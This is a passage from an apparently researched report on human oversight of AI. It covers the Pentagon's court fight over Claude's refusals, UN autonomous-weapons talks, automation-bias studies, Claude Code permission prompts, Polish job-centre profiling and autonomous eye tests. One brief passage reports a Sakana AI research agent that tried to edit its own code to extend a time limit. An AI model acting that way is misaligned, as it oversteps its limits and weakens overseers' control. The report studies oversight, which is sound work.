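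On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law, on which that designation rests, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the first law.

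The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its work for now, though other agencies may still use it. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

The dispute was over who may decide how much human control a weapon needs, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition also leaves open. Neither court decided how much control is needed. A model trained to refuse autonomous strikes responds to its developer's reasons, while the Pentagon wants it to respond to those of military commanders. The Pentagon has a serious argument, because a commander answers to an elected government and a software company doesn't. A refusal mid-operation could also lead to deaths. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the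 majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic would stop Claude from doing work that the department considered necessary and authorised.

The argument for letting a supplier set limits is that "lawful" currently rules out little. No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore also agreeing to whatever a later version permits, while a limit in a contract stays the same until both sides change it. But such a limit binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from another. The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially modify one without the government's approval. It requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary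 exceptions.

### The UN talks in 2026

A treaty could set limits that bind both governments and their suppliers. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November, a group of government experts settled on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

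The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts instead have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity.

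About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, had backed a call for negotiations. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it wouldn't bind the military powers that stayed out.

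### Whether the standard is too vague

If a treaty bans weapons that lack meaningful human control without explaining what that means, each government can declare that its own weapons comply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that policymakers and engineers didn't know which rules or designs should follow from the phrase. Before the 2017 talks, Britain's government called a working definition of "human control" an essential first step, according to Article 36's *UK government*. Its later policy rejects weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", which campaigners criticised in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* for lacking detail. An inspector on the first warship would find a working veto but couldn't tell from the word "meaningful" alone whether it was good enough.

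Defenders of the general wording can argue that a precise rule might be worse. A minimum of 30 seconds for every veto would ban the missile defence even if its operator had an excellent screen, but would permit a drone whose operator has five minutes and a blurred picture. Precise rules also become outdated quickly. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software that finds and strikes a target as a single weapon. A treaty about individual drones might not cover such a chain, while a requirement for human control would still apply. The law of war already relies on general standards. It prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and as Article 36 notes, no formula determines when harm becomes excessive.

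This is a good answer about drafting, but general standards need someone to apply them to particular cases. Courts and regulators do this for "meaningful" involvement in data protection law. Weapons get much less outside scrutiny, so the same vague word leaves a defence ministry with more freedom than a bank. Britain, for example, reviews the legality of new weapons, but Article 36 found in 2013 that the government didn't publish the reviews and kept its rules of engagement confidential.

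The claim that vagueness helps states agree has only partial support. Many governments with different weapons and interests have endorsed some form of human control, and they might not have endorsed a detailed rule. But in November states disagreed mainly over whether to negotiate binding rules at all, and looser wording was unlikely to persuade those that didn't want to be bound.

A treaty could keep the general standard of meaningful human control and add duties that are easier to check. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. States could also limit where and for how long a weapon may run in automatic mode, and require a record of who approved its settings and which test results they had seen. A navy that left its missile defence on automatic under an air route for a week, without such a record, would then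 have broken a specific rule, even if states still disagreed about what "meaningful" means.

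## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The right to veto a missile launch or refuse a loan protects people only if the person who holds it notices when the machine is wrong. Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits often automate a job because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

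### Why review weakens

Machine errors are usually rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can signal problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

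A loan officer whose system is wrong in 1% of cases reads about 99 sound recommendations for every bad one. Even an officer who wants to check each file properly will find it hard to stay alert, which is a separate problem from whether checking is worth the effort. Data & Society similarly argues that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users become complacent.

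Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone using an AI agent has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while also trying to get their own work done. Good judgement also takes preparation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A programmer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of another task has to decide without this preparation.

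Reviewers often see the machine's answer before forming a view, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Automation bias, or trusting a machine over other evidence, can add to this, and can also make a reviewer overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

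Finally, people lose skills they don't use. An operator who used to run a plant well but now only monitors it may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

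Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that if a computer is installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, checking those decisions is an impossible task, since the operator has no good basis for choosing which ones to accept. This is less of a problem when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. For example, a loan officer who is no better than the system at predicting defaults can still phone an applicant's employer and find out that the system used the wrong salary.

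### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has some of the clearest experiments on automation bias, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

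| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, where an AI system would make far fewer errors. Radiologists might therefore be less suspicious of it, but they might also take more care when a patient's treatment depended on the answer.

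In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI.

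Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

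Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an AI system that cites its sources. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them the AI's answer with its citations and let them change their answers. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%).

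The citations made a large difference. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI convincing may have judged its sources more generously. But the result is worrying because a careful reviewer would check the sources.

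The same physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital can therefore gain from using AI even if its staff catch few of the AI's mistakes, so those gains are not evidence that the staff are an effective safeguard.

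### One dangerous command

AI coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and users mostly say yes. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve.

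Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for an experiment they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, and the rest approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

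Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures when it announced that an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most permission prompts by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

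Research on attention would predict the decline over a session. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from testers who were careless from the start and reached their fiftieth prompt sooner because they approved everything quickly.

### Overruling AI for the wrong reasons

Reviewers can also reject AI advice often and still fail to correct its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the team works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

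Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group chose without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

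The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and say they did not find automation bias.

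The discriminatory AI still influenced the results. Professionals who chose without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. People overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and professionals from each country said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. An employer that counted overrides would have seen plenty of apparently independent judgement, but a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is effective, any more than a high approval rate proves that a system is good.

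In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice more closely than the European professionals did. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices tended to match the bias in simulated AI suggestions. The two experiments differed in their participants, tasks and AI advice, so it is hard to say why the European professionals resisted more. In both, however, a biased system led people to make more biased choices.

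### Whether AI erodes reviewers' skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who work with AI agents let the agents do the thinking that good supervision requires, such as looking for evidence and considering alternatives. They then become worse at noticing when an agent has gone wrong, and people who learn a job with an agent may never develop the necessary skills.

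A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is among the best-known evidence for this kind of loss. Sánchez reports that it followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

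A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse without it afterwards than at the start.

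The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In an earlier randomised trial, much of the benefit of AI came from finding small adenomas, so doctors who came to rely on it might get worse at spotting these small growths in particular. The Norwegian clinics also took the AI away completely, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it while it was in routine use around them. The Polish doctors may have just paid less attention when it was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

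Mitchell and colleagues describe another way oversight could get worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. Tired users may approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and training on those approvals would produce more of it. The system would become better at getting approval without becoming more reliable. This is plausible, since other research has found that people prefer AI models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

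They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair point about how hard the job is, but it doesn't show that people's abilities decline permanently. The evidence that reviewers do worse over a long session is stronger than the evidence that months of using AI leave them less skilled.

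### Green's case against oversight rules

A rule that requires a human reviewer could do harm if reviewers catch few errors. Ben Green makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which Mitchell and colleagues cite. He says people can't supervise many of these algorithms in the way the rules require, so the rules give the algorithms unwarranted legitimacy.

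Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software to detect fraud, and critics say it makes too many mistakes. The agency promises that an official will review every case, and the critics drop their objections. If the official then catches only one mistake in seven, the promise protects few of the people wrongly accused, but it lets the agency keep using software it might otherwise have had to fix or give up. The official may also get the blame for the mistakes they miss.

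The harm the rule does depends on what the agency would do without it. The rule makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the software. But if the agency would have let the software decide alone, even a reviewer who catches one mistake in seven provides some protection. Lawmakers could largely meet Green's objection by requiring agencies to show, before they start using the software, that their reviewers catch a reasonable share of known errors. This would demand much more of agencies than naming a person with the power to overrule the software.

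### Which remedies work

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer should anchor on it less. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this order against the reverse in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

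Judging first may still help oversight, despite this result. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with it, so doctors generally gained by agreeing with it. A test of oversight would need cases where the AI was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, though users may like such systems less. But judging first clearly isn't enough, because every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to back the AI's mistake.

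Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI seemed to draw on the doctor's answer, even though it was instructed to work independently. If the AI has the doctor's answer, the two may agree only because that answer influenced the AI. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI finish its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

Warnings about particular answers have done better in a direct test. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher,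 although the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped. The warnings also depend on other AI models, so a mistake that all of them shared would get a green light.

Explanations of how the AI reached its answer are less promising. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

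A better interface could direct reviewers to the cases that most need their attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Faas and colleagues drew 12 suggestions for interface design from these sessions, but haven't tested whether following them helps people catch more errors.

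Asking reviewers to make fewer but larger decisions might also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission prompts. They evidently give plans more thought, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that they would catch a dangerous one. An agent may also not stick to its plan. Data & Society describes a research agent from the company Sakana AI that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend it. Someone who approved the plan and read the finished results could easily have missed this.

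Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to use planted errors to help reviewers as well as measure them, by giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. This remedy for poor review of AI remains a proposal, and Anthropic's experiment used a planted command only to measure how testers behaved.

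Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry a similar risk. If a lender's system is wrong in 1% of cases and the lender plants errors in another 2%, the system will seem to make three times as many errors as it does. Staff might then recheck decisions it makes well. The lender could reduce this risk by telling staff that some cases are tests and identifying each test afterwards.

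Mitchell and colleagues also propose limits on workload, including compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes work. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which makes a cap on prompts per session seem sensible, but the experiment didn't compare testers with and without a cap. A cap would also leave most of the problem in place, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

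To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. Hospitals could likewise have doctors do some procedures without AI, though it isn't clear how many would be enough. The Polish doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell.

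## How organisations limit or extend what AI decides

How well someone reviews an AI system's work depends partly on their attention and skill, and partly on their employer. The employer decides how many cases they review, how much effort it takes to disagree with the system, and who answers for a mistake. These conditions can give the system more authority in practice than the rules grant it, or less.

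### A score that was only advice

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" by their supposed employment potential. The first was for people who could probably find work quickly, the second for those who needed more help, and the third for those with the most serious difficulties. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most job-support programmes, and they had no procedure for appealing against it.

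The software based its score on 24 items. Eight, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records. For the other 16, a counsellor interviewed the person and picked answers from lists that the person couldn't see. The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change, so formally counsellors made every decision.

Counsellors rarely disagreed with the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite an early ministry figure of 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Other counts put the share of cases below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

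Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change one. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. If a justification took two minutes to write, changing a profile would have made the average interview almost 40% longer.

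Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on this kind of oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish policy was ambiguous because the ministry wanted counsellors to make the final decision but also wanted decisions to be uniform across almost 350 towns and cities. Caseloads and nervousness about supervisors are organisational influences. Professionalism plausibly includes how far counsellors felt responsible for the decision, and technology includes the justification box and the warning. Training staff to resist automation bias might help with professionalism, but it wouldn't shorten the queue or remove the warning.

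### What a low override rate can hide

The scores were unlikely to be right often enough to justify a very low override rate. The ministry tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. It never estimated anyone's chances of finding a job, so there was no clear standard for judging whether a score was right. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so staff probably didn't agree with more than 99% of its results.

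Counsellors may still have controlled the result through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work left out homelessness and criminal records, though both came up repeatedly in interviews. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers, such as when someone would accept a three-hour daily commute only for good pay.

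Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that staff were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. AlgorithmWatch reports that some unemployed people also learned to game it after a campaign group went to court and published the scoring rules.

Suppose counsellors handle 1,000 cases, override the software in six, and in another 100 choose answers that will produce the profile they want. The software would record 994 acceptances, although counsellors had decided at least 106 of the cases. Nobody knows how often counsellors chose answers this way. The ministry could have found out by having a second counsellor interview some of the same people without seeing the first set of answers. It could also have checked whether suspiciously many scores fell just inside the boundary of a profile.

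The low override rate therefore probably means that counsellors often deferred to the software and sometimes covertly steered its result through the answers they ticked. The software had more authority in practice than it was formally given, though in fewer cases than the rate suggests. Steering is also a poor substitute for an open override, because the counsellor's reasons are not recorded. A counsellor could use it to help an applicant out of sympathy or harm one out of prejudice, and the applicant would not know which answers had been ticked.

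Financial incentives made the profiles matter more. Job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. A profile determined which programmes someone could apply for, but staff still chose who got the scarce places. One manager told employees that "you have to pick raisins and invest in them", and encouraged them to give training to motivated people from the first profile, who were the most likely to find work afterwards. Counsellors at one office met people in the second profile as often as once a week but some in the third only twice a year. The software's scores in effect rationed counsellors' time, although no rule gave them that function.

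Poland's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which data the profiling system could use. The government then decided to scrap profiling by December 2019. Campaigners, judges and the country's human rights commissioner brought about this decision. Counsellors could overrule the system but had mostly let its results stand.

### Inspectors who passed over better advice

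In a 2016 pilot, by contrast, restaurant inspectors in a large American city had a list of restaurants recommended for inspection but mostly followed their own choices. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) examines the pilot, and a working version (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives detailed figures.

Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then added the restaurants that two algorithms ranked highest and shuffled the list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, while the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list. It told them that it had used data to help pick the extra restaurants but didn't mention algorithms.

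The algorithms identified dirtier restaurants than the inspectors did. Inspectors gave each violation from 1 point, for a minor defect, to 5, for a serious risk of illness. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, and those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complicated one, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. But inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, compared with 27% of those that only the complicated algorithm had ranked highly and 29% of those that only the simple one had.

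If the unvisited restaurants were as dirty as the visited ones, ten inspections chosen by inspectors would uncover about 68 points of violations, compared with about 118 for ten chosen by the algorithms. The true gain could be smaller, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped.

The reason inspectors gave most often for skipping a restaurant was distance, but an unvisited restaurant from the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors did better at reaching overdue or more popular restaurants, or at finding more serious violations. In the published paper, they conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other goals of the department, but without improving outcomes. The inspectors may have relied on old rules of thumb. For example, unlike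 the algorithms, they favoured businesses that had been open for longer.

Staff treated the Polish software and the American algorithms very differently, although both only gave advice. One likely reason is that the Polish software's profile stood unless a counsellor changed it, while a recommended restaurant went unvisited unless an inspector chose to go. Inspectors didn't have to justify skipping a restaurant in writing. They also couldn't have finished their lists, and reached 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on them.

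Managers can therefore shift authority between people and a system without changing the software. The American city could have shortened the lists or asked for a reason each time an inspector skipped a restaurant. This might have led to better inspections, but a similar requirement in Poland helped keep a poor score in place. An organisation should find out whether staff overrides improve decisions before it makes overriding harder.

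The value of letting people override an algorithm can also vary from person to person. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that looked only at the average might end overrides even for the few judges who used them well.

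Inspection departments rarely restrict inspectors' right to make the final decision. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments, and all gave inspectors considerable authority. Managers in the earlier round of interviews said that inspectors know things the software doesn't. One explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches. In Athey and colleagues' model, people who keep the final say have more incentive to learn about each case, which may be another reason to leave it with inspectors. The pilot didn't test whether inspectors would have worked less hard without the final say.

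### Eye tests that few clinics use

Some AI systems have formal permission to decide alone. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system determines whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor reading the images first. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In its main trial of 900 patients, it flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

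Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. At those rates, the system would refer about 249 patients, including 74 who don't have it. It would clear the other 751, including 26 who have the disease, and its decision would stand until their next test.

Few American patients get an AI eye test for diabetic retinopathy. Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, tracked the billing code for these tests, which dates from January 2021. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had any imaging for retinopathy, and that AI use was minimal. The news report *Doctors rarely use AI-assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy* puts the AI share at 0.09% of eye exams, in a database covering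 almost 5 million patients and 62 healthcare organisations. If the same share of all those patients had an AI test, that would be about 4,500 people.

Billing codes miss any tests that clinics don't bill for separately, so actual use may be higher. The manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, but they may not use it often.

Unused authority explains only part of this gap, because many patients don't get tested and so there is no decision to make. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* notes that the United States has no national screening programme and that fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye tests. Greater trust in AI wouldn't help patients whose clinics lack the camera needed for the test.

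Some clinics recheck the AI's work. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a programme that screened 1,052 patients with IDx-DR and also had people read images. Rechecking can find errors, but it takes time. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* describes another programme, where patients got results within 48 hours from AI alone but waited up to seven days when human readers were involved, with or without AI. The delay may matter because patients who get results sooner seem more likely to see a specialist. KFF Health News cites a Stanford study in which follow-up after a positive result was three times as likely with AI.

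Payment problems also limited use of the tests. For almost three years after the authorisation, clinics had no billing code for them. Regional contractors for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, then set different prices. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* reported that several contractors paid $54.51 per test, but the one for Kentucky and Ohio didn't accept that rate.

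Such differences can decide whether a small clinic offers the test. If the camera and software cost $12,000 a year and each test takes $15 of staff time, a clinic paid $54.51 per test breaks even at about 304 tests a year, while one paid $35 needs 600. Medicare has since set a national rate, which Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, welcomed as historic. The American Diabetes Association had already backed the test in its 2020 care standards, and a widely used measure of healthcare quality had begun to count it, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022). Use was still minimal in Shah and colleagues' data, even though the billing code existed during the period they cover, so being able to bill for the test wasn't enough by itself to make its use widespread.

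A clinic also has to fit the test into a normal visit. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of 18 studies, lists problems such as input errors and software that overwrote earlier images when staff tried again. A camera that finds the pupil by itself helped. The healthcare provider Sutter Health tested AI cameras during regular appointments at six sites for three months, and *Sutter Health's use of AI-enabled cameras gets eye-opening results* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that they fitted in well.

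Doctors have less reason to recheck IDx-DR's results just to protect themselves, because its manufacturer accepts contractual liability for them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. Doctors may still worry that the test, which checks for only one disease, could miss others, such as a melanoma in the eye.

Liability probably matters more where nobody has settled who is responsible. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) gives liability concerns as one reason clinics rarely let AI diagnose eye disease alone. Eye specialists in a Swiss survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025), also named legal, liability and data protection concerns among the main barriers to using AI.

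One compromise is to have an eye specialist check every image the AI flags as abnormal, while the clinic accepts the ones it labels normal without review. This puts human review where the AI's mistakes are least dangerous. In the example of 1,000 patients, the specialist could correct the 74 false alarms but would never see the 26 patients whose disease the AI missed, because its normal results are final.

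### Cars that let drivers look away

Carmakers have also struggled to sell cars that are allowed to drive without supervision. In conditionally automated driving, or "Level 3" on the industry's scale, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver can look away from the road but must take over when the system alerts them. The more common Level 2 systems may steer and brake for most of a journey, but the driver has to supervise throughout.

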